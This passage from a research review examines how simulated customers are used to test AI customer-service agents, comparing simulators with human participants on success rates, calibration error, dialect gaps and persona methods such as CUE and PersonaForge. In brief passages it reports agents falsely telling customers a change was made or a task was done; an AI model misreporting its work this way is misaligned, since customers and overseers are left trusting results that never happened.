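2. Software picks valid sequences of tools, and a model fills in real records from the database.
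3. A model turns each sequence into a customer's request, and the customer receives an emotional instruction to suit it.
4. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B attempts the task with Qwen3-235B as the customer.
5. The researchers keep the conversation only if the final database is correct and the customer didn't leave dissatisfied.

They generated 7,048 conversations, of which 2,723 passed. Limiting three domains to 250 conversations each left 1,958 across all ten domains, and they trained three small Qwen3 models on these. The table gives success rates before and after training.

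| Model | GLM-5.2 as customer | Qwen3-235B as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.1% → 36.3% | 6.0% → 25.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.2% → 51.4% | 18.0% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% → 54.7% | 24.4% → 38.1% |

The trained models gained about 14 to 20 points with Qwen3-235B, which had played the customer in training, and 17 to 25 points with GLM-5.2, which they hadn't trained with. They therefore hadn't just learned to handle one simulator. But GLM-5.2 followed the same kind of emotional instruction, so the result shows that the gains carry over to a different customer model more than to different customer behaviour.

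The models also became more consistent. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved in all three runs rose from 22.6% to 37.5% after training. Among its failed runs, the share in which it seriously misread something or stopped too early fell from 52.6% to 31.0%, and the share with a seriously wrong tool call fell from 38.4% to 20.0%, according to the model that classified the faults.

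Much of the gain depends on the model having trained on the same domains. Singh and colleagues trained a second set of models on 1,498 conversations from just four domains: airline, retail, telecom and telehealth. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, the 8-billion-parameter version improved from about 58% to 76% on those four domains, but only from about 24% to 27% on the six that were not in its training data. The training and test tasks in the four domains also share databases, so the model had trained with the same records, tools and rules.

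The same caution applies to the improvements on τ-bench and τ-Trait. The τ-Trait customers are played by a Llama model steered with trait vectors, so they are less familiar to the trained models than customers played by GLM-5.2. But τ-Emotion-Bench took its airline, retail, telecom and telehealth environments directly from those two benchmarks, so the tasks and customers were new to the trained models but the environments were not.

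It is also unclear whether the emotional customers contributed anything. Singh and colleagues argue that simulating customers who leave when an agent asks too much helps to select efficient conversations. In the data behind their main models, only 526 of the 4,325 rejected conversations ended with the customer leaving, and a plain check of the database would have rejected most of those too, because the task wasn't finished. Most of the customers in the conversations they kept were excited or peaceful, and may not have been difficult.

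One comparison supports the researchers' explanation. The agent made more tool calls than follow-up questions to the customer in 78.9% of Tracer's training conversations, compared with 55.6% in AReaL and 22.0% in Simia, two other collections. Models trained on Tracer's data were also more successful than those trained on either of the others. But the collections differ in many other ways, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would be to generate the same tasks with neutral customers, train the same models on them and compare the results.

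Such a test could also show whether Tracer makes agents less sensitive to emotion. A model that learns to use a shop's tools correctly should do better with every customer, so scores for neutral customers are needed to tell whether the gap between them and emotional customers has narrowed. The smaller study by Shim and colleagues shows a narrower gap, but only with the simulator used for training.

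Neither team tested its trained agents with people as customers. The people in Singh and colleagues' trials played the agent, not the customer.

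## Comparing simulated customers with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people and kept the agent, the tasks and the automatic check. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people did each task, for 495 conversations. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and picked 18 retail tasks that ranged from very hard to very easy. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each.

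The people in both studies were playing a role. They read an instruction like the one for Mei Davis and typed to the agent in a chat window, with no money or luggage of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the conversations, keeping only those in which the person had made a reasonable effort to follow the instruction. This removes careless participants, but probably also some of the confusion that a company's agent has to deal with.

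The studies differ in whether they asked people to play a personality. Seshadri and colleagues deleted sentences such as "You are detail-oriented" from the instructions and told people to talk as they normally would. Zhou and colleagues asked people to act out both the request and the personality in their instructions.

### How people write to an agent

In Zhou and colleagues' study, 1.0% of messages had three words or fewer when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 29.0% when people did. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and it hedged twice as often (14.6% against 7.3%).

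Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in politeness, 39.2% for the simulator and 19.9% for people. Their simulator also asked questions in 18.8% of its messages, compared with 9.8% for people. But its messages averaged 13.4 words, within the range for the different groups of people (11.2 to 14.8).

In one airline conversation, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent brings up another booking. The human customer says it is the wrong one, gives a second number, answers the agent's next question with "No" and then writes "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, in the same role, apologises for not knowing the right number, asks the agent to help find it, and suggests adding three bags to the other booking in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common such reactions are.

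People also used more accusatory language than the simulators, such as "This is ridiculous", but they rarely expressed emotion openly. On a subset of 50 tasks, 1.3% of people's messages contained a word of emotion or frustration, the same share as for GPT-5-mini with its ordinary instructions. A simulated customer who rages in every message would therefore be less like these people than the polite one. The counts cover all of the customer's messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent, so they don't measure whether simulators get annoyed at the right moments. They do suggest that the people in this study made things harder for the agent mainly by being short and blunt.

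### One score for resemblance

Zhou and colleagues combine their measures into an index from 0 to 100. For each kind of behaviour, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its short messages score 200 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7. The researchers average these scores within four areas: style, how much information the customer gives, clarification, and reactions to errors. The index is the mean of those four averages and two other scores, one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's and one for outcome calibration.

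The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5.

Only one-sixth of the index concerns the agent's success, which is a problem for a persona test. GPT-5.1 had the fourth-highest index of the 31 simulators, but the agent's success rates with it were off by an average of 17.2 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked 28th, they were off by only 8.1 points, no more than the difference between one group of people and another. A tester who chose the simulator that behaved most like a person could easily get a worse estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

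In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, researchers deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, such as replacing the user's goal, ending the conversation early or telling the simulator to approve broken work. The behavioural part of Zhou and colleagues' index didn't fall reliably in any of these cases. The users were building things such as web apps and games, not asking for refunds, and the researchers were promoting their own set of measures. Still, a measure that doesn't reliably fall when the goal is replaced can't show that a simulated customer is asking for the right thing.

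### How often the agent succeeded

GPT-5.2 solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". The simulators that didn't raise its success rate included all four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble with complicated instructions. An agent can do badly with a simulated customer because the customer is realistic or because it is incompetent, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

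There is also some doubt about what the rate measures. After each conversation, people said whether the agent had done what they wanted. Of the runs that failed the automatic check, they judged 70.6% successful (127 of 180, at a success rate of 63.6%). They judged a third of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. On these figures, people were about as likely to think the task was done whether the run passed or failed the check, though the two percentages may group the survey answers slightly differently.

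People playing the customer can misjudge a run because they can't see the database. They could easily take a false report, like the one Kimi K2 gave Omar Davis, for a success. τ-bench's check can also be wrong, since it accepts only one final state and later audits have found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Some of the 127 runs must be agent failures that the customer didn't notice, and others acceptable outcomes that the check rejected. Zhou and colleagues' figures don't show how many there were of each.

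People could also report in the survey that the agent had failed because of a company rule and had explained this clearly. The check passed 81% of those runs, so people and the check agreed better about refusals.

This uncertainty also applies to persona tests. If anger lowers the success rate by five points, it is unclear whether a customer would notice or mind the extra failures. Having the simulator fill in the survey doesn't help much. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its scores were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's resemblance to a human clerk and by 18% for its overall performance.

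### The calibration error

An average can hide errors that cancel out. To avoid this, Seshadri and colleagues first sorted tasks by difficulty. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, which gives six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, and picked three tasks at each level. The calibration error is then

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on the tasks in group i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the conversations with people that belong to that group. The bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction.

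Two of the groups had especially large gaps with US participants:

| Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 |

If both groups have the same weight, the error for the pair is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9. Over all six groups, it was 15.1. The plain average success rates are much closer, at 50% in simulation and 45.2% with US participants. The simulated average is 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. Simulated success rates were too low for the hardest tasks and too high for those of medium difficulty, and these errors mostly cancel out in the average.

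Some of the pessimism about the hardest tasks would appear even if simulators behaved exactly like people. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will therefore include some where it was unlucky, and it would do better on those at the next attempt with either a person or a simulator. A simulated success rate of 0% also can't be too high, so any error in that group counts as pessimism.

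This doesn't explain the middling group. The agent solved about 68% of all the retail tasks with this simulator, so tasks that it solved 60% of the time should do slightly better on a rerun, not fall to 39%. But the group had only three tasks, and one instruction that people find confusing could account for much of the gap. The groups weren't very stable either. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulations with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. They attribute this to the change in the prompt, but with five runs per task, many would have moved anyway. A task with a true success rate of 60% succeeds in exactly three of five runs only about 35% of the time.

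Zhou and colleagues adapted the formula and grouped tasks more reliably. They sorted tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator matter much less. The errors ranged from 8.1 to 33.9 points. GPT-4o, the simulator that Seshadri and colleagues had tested, had an error of 9.6. The three groups of people had an error of 8.1 when compared with one another, so GPT-4o predicted the agent's results with one group of people nearly as well as another group would have.

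The two results for GPT-4o, 15.1 and 9.6, don't directly contradict each other. The smaller study has as many very hard and very easy tasks as middling ones, and its participants are more varied. It also uses a different agent, which can affect the simulated customer's performance. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tests the same simulator with agents that have different reply styles. The simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the agent reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the agent repeated what it had just tried, because the simulator no longer had to remember it. A simulator that works well with GPT-5.2 may therefore lose track of its task with an agent that says less.

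### Different people and different simulators

Among the people in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the study had only 22 Black speakers in this age group. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the rates were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

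The calibration error was 11.7 for the first dialect group and 20.3 for the second. Both comparisons used the same simulated results, so the simulator represented the second group less accurately.

Participants reported their own dialect, and the study recruited by race as well, so it can't establish that wording caused the gap. The agent made the right kind of tool call with wrong values in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, against 25.2% with the other group, which is some evidence that the gap involves the details in the conversation. The agent may have misread these speakers' messages, or they may have given it different details.

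None of these people was assigned a temper, yet the 11-point gap between them is larger than the average effect of vagueness in ECom-Bench. Testing with personas that range from calm to furious but all write the same polished English would not reveal this gap.

The choice of simulator also matters. Besides the two Claude models, Seshadri and colleagues tried GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer. They ran the full set of retail tasks three times with each, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

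| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap of nearly 9 points between the two Claude models is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The newer model may be better at following instructions or, as Seshadri and colleagues point out, it may have seen τ-bench tasks during training. Nobody tested this agent with people on the full set of tasks, so we can't tell which of the four figures is closest to its performance with people. Changing the simulator in τ-Emotion-Bench shifted scores even more.

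### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent alone caused 22 of the failures with simulated customers and 11 of those with people, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation overstates the agent's own mistakes and hides problems caused by ambiguity, misunderstanding and people who follow only part of the instruction.

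Role-play probably exaggerates this problem. Participants fail the task if they forget the second half of an assigned errand, but a real customer who makes only one request may have only one. Real customers also usually know what they want to return. They can still give the wrong order number or misunderstand an offer, so role-play doesn't cause all the human failures, but 62.2% is probably too high for an actual shop.

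Agents succeed more often with simulators, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this easy mode to cooperative customers who volunteer information, put up with errors and never get really frustrated. But some of the difference could come from people's mistakes in carrying out the instruction, which even-tempered people can make too. The researchers compared simulators with people on many features at once, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

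### What this means for personas

Both studies support adding difficult customers to a test. People often give short answers and leave out details, but simulated customers rarely do, so an agent that has dealt only with the standard simulated customer has had little practice handling such replies.

But neither study shows that a simulated angry customer affects an agent the way a real one does, because neither compared calm and angry versions of the same task.

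Matching the human success rate doesn't show that a persona is realistic, because the agent may fail with people for different reasons. Suppose an agent succeeds with 78% of ordinary simulated customers, 64% of angry ones and 64% of people. If the people were calm and the agent failed because their instructions were muddled, the match is a coincidence. The agent would make different mistakes with the angry simulated customers than with people, and fixing one kind wouldn't fix the other.

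A simulator can also get both success rates wrong but correctly measure the difference between two customers, which is what a persona test needs to measure. Suppose anger lowers the success rate from 78% to 70% with simulated customers and from 64% to 56% with people. Both simulated rates are 14 points too high, but the effect of anger is 8 points in each case.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that in social science experiments, how realistic simulated responses looked was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the effect of a treatment. Some improvements in realism made the estimated effects less accurate.

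A customer's anger is normally related to what the agent has just said. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared pushback from real and simulated users in 1,777 real chatbot conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. People pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message in the same conversations, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted much more to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold.

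Two Claude models came closer to matching people. Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. Both rates are far too high, but the gap between them is similar to the gap for people and in the same direction. Models rather than people made nearly all the judgments in this study, and the conversations weren't about customer service. The distinction between how often a behavior occurs and when it occurs still applies, because a simulated customer could be angry as often as real customers are but at the wrong times.

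*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) is closer to a business setting and has the rare advantage of real customers, who were talking to an AI sales agent from a Chinese matchmaking service. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real messages so far and had it write the customer's next one. Customers who never bought anything resisted the agent in 25.1% of their real messages, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers spent much more time considering the offer.

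Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, perfunctory or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth, but the simulator now made the eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that it had made the wrong customers impatient.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the simulator is given only the conversation so far, while a real customer's next message also reflects private feelings that later help decide whether the customer buys. Without those feelings, even a perfect simulator would make buyers seem a little too reluctant and non-buyers a little too keen. This problem doesn't affect the first result, that an ordinary simulator shows about half as much resistance as real non-buyers. A persona could supply the missing feelings if the tester knows which customers have them.

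In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of personality in 2,000 simulated conversations and in conversations with 290 people. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a reason to hide information, for example as a sales agent. GPT-4o played both sides in the simulations, and the researchers set the simulated person's extraversion and agreeableness to high or low.

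In the simulated hiring negotiations, personality had the largest effects. Conversations with extraverted candidates were warmer, and agreeable candidates got worse deals. With people, personality mattered less and the agent's features mattered more, especially whether it displayed some of its reasoning. In the simulated sales conversations, however, displaying the reasoning had the strongest effect.

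This comparison is only limited evidence that simulations exaggerate the effect of personality, because the two groups weren't evenly matched. The simulated customers had extreme traits by design, while the people had their own personalities, and only 25 of the 290 scored low on agreeableness. One of the five scenarios had only two such people. A study with so few disagreeable participants could easily miss a real effect. Extraversion is a better test, because 118 people scored high and 172 low. The hiring negotiations with people did show a moderate benefit from extraversion. The method Cohen and colleagues used also gives no significance tests for the individual effects.

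Other evidence also points towards exaggeration. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models produced effects two to three times as large as people did. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a test that takes place in visual worlds, skill raised task success from 50.0% to 79.3% for people and from 25.0% to 100.0% for simulated users. The human figures compare people's first and last attempts without help, while the simulated ones compare assigned novices with assigned experts, so the difference in skill wasn't the same size in both groups. Persona tests often have the same problem, because a simulator told to be angry may be much angrier than most angry customers.

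A persona instruction can also change traits of the simulated customer that it doesn't mention. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, gave simulated users the same persona but different experiences, and found that characteristics that should have stayed fixed, such as demographic details, differed between the two conditions. The model fills in whatever the persona leaves out with details that suit the situation. Similarly, when a tester adds anger, the model might also make the customer less educated or less familiar with the product, and a fall in the agent's score would then not be due to anger alone. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user about characteristics that ought to be the same in both conditions. If the answers differ, the model is simulating different people in the two conditions.

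The missing experiment would have people play the customer in the same τ-bench tasks, with a calm or an angry instruction assigned at random. The tester could then compare how far anger lowers the agent's success rate with people and with simulated customers. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take about 770 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues collected more than 1,300, so a study of this size is feasible. People acting angry might exaggerate, as models do, but they would at least exaggerate in the way people do.

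### The case for stress tests

A test can be useful even if it doesn't resemble ordinary service. If an agent tells a sceptical customer that it has made a change when it hasn't, the agent is at fault, however few customers talk like that. One such conversation is enough to show that the fault exists, and the developer can read it, fix the cause and run it again without knowing how many real customers are sceptical or whether they would use the same words.

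Some researchers design simulated customers to expose an agent's weaknesses. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) evaluates a simulated customer on whether it is realistic, keeps to its assigned role, and exposes weaknesses in a fixed service agent in rare but realistic situations.

Seshadri and colleagues compared failures and found that the agent was to blame for a larger share of those with simulated customers than of those with people. This difference distorts estimates of how often customers will be disappointed, but it makes simulation more useful for finding faults in the agent, because fewer of the failed conversations to be read will have failed for other reasons.

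This defence holds only if the task is still solvable and a person could plausibly send the simulated customer's messages. Companies don't need an agent that can cope with a customer who makes up order numbers and forgets the request. The tester also has to read the failed conversations, because a broken simulator could lower the score too. Even then, a stress test doesn't show which faults matter most. An agent might fail with 30% of simulated angry customers but almost never meet a real one who behaves that way, while a fault that affects terse, polite, slightly confused people goes unnoticed because no persona covers them.

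For the same reason, passing is less informative than failing. Zhou and colleagues write that an agent that does well has shown it can handle "that simulator's choices" about sharing information and reacting to mistakes. They recommend using simulators to compare agents on many tasks, repeating a smaller set with people, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. The smaller set should include easy and hard tasks from each kind of service. With personas, it would also need versions of each task with calm and difficult customers, because the ranking can stay the same even when the measured effect of anger is wrong.

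## Fitting simulated customers to real conversations

An obvious way to fix simulated customers that are too polite and helpful is to prompt them to act more like people. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 τ-bench tasks, half airline and half retail, with GPT-5-mini as the customer and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Drawing on what they had learned from people playing the customer, they told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

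| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with a word of emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Index of resemblance to people | | 70.9 | 64.6 |
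| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But it expressed more uncertainty than people do, and it used fewer emotional words than before, although the prompt asked for frustration. The calibration error, the gap between success rates with simulated customers and with people, rose by 11 percentage points. Because the prompt changed six things at once, we can't tell from the trial which instruction raised the error. Zhou and colleagues call it a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting can never work.

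Seshadri and colleagues reran their 18 retail tasks after telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions at most once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In a separate test, they instead gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from one country. This lowered the error for India by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenya by 8.6.

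These gains may be mostly noise. Each difficulty group has a fixed simulated success rate, so the error changes only when tasks move between groups, and many would move in a rerun even with the old prompt. The overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90.

### Three ways to learn from data

The author of a corrective prompt has to guess which instructions matter. Other researchers try to learn them from real conversations.

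The most direct way to fit a simulated customer to real conversations is to train a model to write the user's side of them. Chat models normally learn to write the assistant's replies, but UserLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, learned to write the user's messages from a description of the task and the conversation so far. It has no persona setting, so a tester can't ask it to play a particular kind of person.

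UserLM did poorly as a customer in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, scoring 62.0 on their index against 71.2 for GPT-4o. It averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, while people averaged 2.6. It also sounded certain in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

RealUserSim puts profiles from people's ChatGPT conversations into the prompt without changing the model. Any model can then play the customer, so testers can switch to a better one when it comes out. But they can only sample or recombine profiles already in the collection.

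*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single real request and has a language model infer who might have sent it. The persona covers occupation, personality type, technical skill and areas of knowledge. The model also writes a scenario and a set of "connected memories", background facts for the simulated user to reveal gradually. In one profile, a finance manager is planning to buy a company through an Irish subsidiary. The memories cover the tax structure, a comparison of tax rates in three places, and how to register with the Irish tax authority.

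The memories seem to make a large difference, because a simulated user with no hidden background had little left to say after the first message. In a test with 40 personas, follow-up messages averaged 80% of the opening message's length with memories and 58% without them.

### Whether people can spot the simulated user

Lv and colleagues also tested whether people could tell their simulated users from real ones. They used 16 conversations from real users, 16 from the full version of PersonaForge, and 16 from each of two reduced versions. They matched the number of messages, removed differences in formatting and shuffled the conversations. The annotators then decided whether each user was a person or a model.

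They were right 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They judged the user to be human in 75% of the real conversations, 72% of the PersonaForge ones, and 66% and 62% of those from the reduced versions.

The test was small. The percentages are consistent with two judgments per conversation, in which case 51.6% would be 33 correct answers out of 64, counting only the real users and the full version. With so few judgments, the annotators' true accuracy could be between about 40% and 63%. They also judged most of the users to be human whichever version they read, and the full version was judged human only two more times than the better of the two reduced versions. Because the test barely separated the full version from the reduced ones, it provides little evidence about how realistic the full version is.

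Even a larger test with the same result wouldn't establish anything about agents' scores, because the annotators judged how the users wrote, and nobody compared agents' success rates with these simulated users and with real people. Matching the number of messages also hid differences in when users give up, which affect an agent's score. And the users were asking a general assistant for help with their work, which is unlike asking a shop for a refund.

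Training an agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on 6,300 PersonaForge conversations raised its score on the researchers' own benchmark from 76.2% to 80.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in that benchmark, so the gain doesn't show that people would find the agent better.

### How CUE turns a conversation into a customer

Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE) combines some of these ideas. Anjali Kantharuban and Jonas Mueller of Handshake AI describe it in *CUEing User Simulators*, published in October 2026. They trained it on up to 170,000 conversations, most about tasks such as bookings and customer support.

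To create the training examples, four language models write what they would have said in the user's place at selected points in a real conversation. GPT-5.4 Mini compares these replies with the person's real message, and the person with five other people. It then writes commands that describe the differences, such as "keep replies very brief". Software rejects commands that mention products, account details or company rules, because the commands should describe the person, not the task. It also rejects a command that calls the user angry or frustrated if the conversation contains only phrases such as "ok" and "thanks".

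Once trained, CUE works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the customer's messages, together with the agent's messages before them, and turns the conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A small language model, the decoder, turns those numbers into as many as 15 written commands. Some describe behaviour common to most people, some this particular customer, and some the writing style.
3. The software finds training conversations with similar numbers and takes eight short sample messages from them.
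4. It adds the commands and samples to the benchmark's ordinary customer prompt, and any language model can then play the customer.

To create a new customer, another model generates a list of 1,024 numbers that resembles the lists from real conversations, and the decoder turns it into commands. Testers can also ask for customers similar to a chosen group. A company could therefore select its conversations with impatient customers and generate more customers like them, though Kantharuban and Mueller didn't test this.

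In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange earbuds for the cheapest other pair in the same order with a lower water-resistance rating, which costs $232.49. The shop also sells a suitable pair for $226.49, but it isn't in the order. The person playing the customer asked only for "the cheapest option", accepted the $226.49 pair when the agent offered it, and so failed the task.

The CUE customer, built from that person's conversation, did mention the order at the start. When the agent listed both pairs, the customer chose the $226.49 pair and failed in the same way as the person. A customer with no persona chose correctly. The CUE commands contained no mention of earbuds and no instruction to make a mistake. The match may still be partly luck, because the CUE customer chose correctly in two other runs of the same task.

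### Looking human and predicting outcomes

Kantharuban and Mueller evaluated CUE against 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They measured three kinds of fidelity, or resemblance to people. Naturalness is whether a simulated customer seems human, mimicry is whether it resembles the particular person it copies, and coverage is whether a group of simulated customers varies as much as a group of people. They separately measured outcome calibration, which is whether the agent succeeded as often with simulated customers as with people, failed in the same ways, and was to blame as often.

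The table compares one measure of naturalness with two measures of outcomes. For naturalness, Claude Sonnet 5 read a real and a simulated conversation and tried to pick the real one. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and 0.5 means it could always tell them apart. PPol repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas and keeps the versions whose customers behave most like people.

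| Model playing the customer | Method | How easily a judge could tell | Agent's success rate | Failures caused by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 61% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No persona | 0.44 | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UserLM | 0.41 | 22% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PPol | 0.18 | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RealUserSim | 0.33 | 26% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CUE | 0.26 | 29% | 34% |
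| GPT-5.4 Mini | No persona | 0.44 | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | PPol | 0.09 | 39% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 0.26 | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.26 | 71% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | No persona | 0.38 | 40% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | PPol | 0.17 | 27% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 0.34 | 30% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.12 | 73% | 15% |

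With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol's customers were the hardest to tell from people, but the agent's success rate was 22 points lower with them than with people. The customer with no persona was almost always easy to spot, yet the agent's success rate with it was only 9 points too high. With Llama, the success rate with the no-persona customer was the closest to the human rate, though it was still 21 points off.

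A simulated customer can look human and still predict outcomes badly. Someone judging whether the customer seems human sees the whole conversation, including the short replies, missing capitals and reluctance to answer, but the outcome may depend on one message, such as the one that gives the order number or picks the replacement. A persona can make that message worse, because the model has to be terse or evasive while also keeping track of its task. A simulated customer with no persona tells the agent what it needs to know, as most people do.

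The 40% figure for Gemini with no persona may be a mistake. The estimate and error range are the same as Llama's. In the published counts, Gemini failed in only 212 of the roughly 560 paired runs where the person had failed, which fits a success rate nearer 70%. If that is the true rate, then with Gemini too, the customer with no persona was closer to people than CUE was.

RealUserSim with GPT-5.4 Mini produced a 56% success rate, the closest to the rate with human customers, but partly because its simulated customers made mistakes. They caused 59% of the failures, so they spoiled about 26% of all runs, compared with about 8% for people. A developer reading the failed conversations would spend most of the time on mistakes the agent didn't make.

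RealUserSim matches people much more closely when the comparison leaves out failures caused by the customer or the test software. The agent's success rate is then 75% with people, 75% with RealUserSim on GPT-5.4 Mini and 81% with no persona. The remaining runs aren't a fair sample, since customers may make more mistakes on hard tasks. Still, the result suggests that some personas bring the success rate closer to the rate with people when the simulated customer reliably carries out its task, which Shim and colleagues' fact tracker is meant to help it do.

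CUE did better at reproducing the types of mistakes the agent makes with people. With GPT-5.4 Mini, about 18% of the agent's failures under CUE would have to change category to match the mix seen with people, compared with 24% with no persona and 27% with RealUserSim. GPT-5.6 Terra assigned the categories, and a researcher corrected one of the last 100 labels checked.

Copying a particular person added little to predictions about that person's conversation. On a score where 1 means every success and failure matched, CUE scored 0.57 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and the customer with no persona scored 0.56. Random guesses with the same success rates would score about 0.50. With Gemini, the scores were 0.62 and 0.56. The encoder had already read the person's complete conversation, so these predictions weren't forecasts.

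The setup around the simulator also affects the results, so a published simulator may behave quite differently in another tester's software. In this evaluation, the agent's success rate with UserLM was 39 points too low. Zhou and colleagues ran UserLM with the same agent on nearly the same tasks and found a calibration error of 14 points, so the overall rate was off by at most 14 points.

### Checks an evaluator can afford

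The small human test that Zhou and colleagues recommend could consist of 40 tasks, some easy and some hard, from two kinds of service. With three people per task for each of two agents, that makes 240 conversations, or about 38 hours of participants' time at the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected. If the agents succeed about 60% of the time, a sample of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points between them, but it may miss smaller ones.

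Reading conversations costs less than recruiting customers. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated the user's messages in 150 conversations per use case for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the goal. An evaluator could also ask readers to record who caused each failure. That step alone would have revealed flaws in most of the simulators in the table, including some with a plausible success rate.

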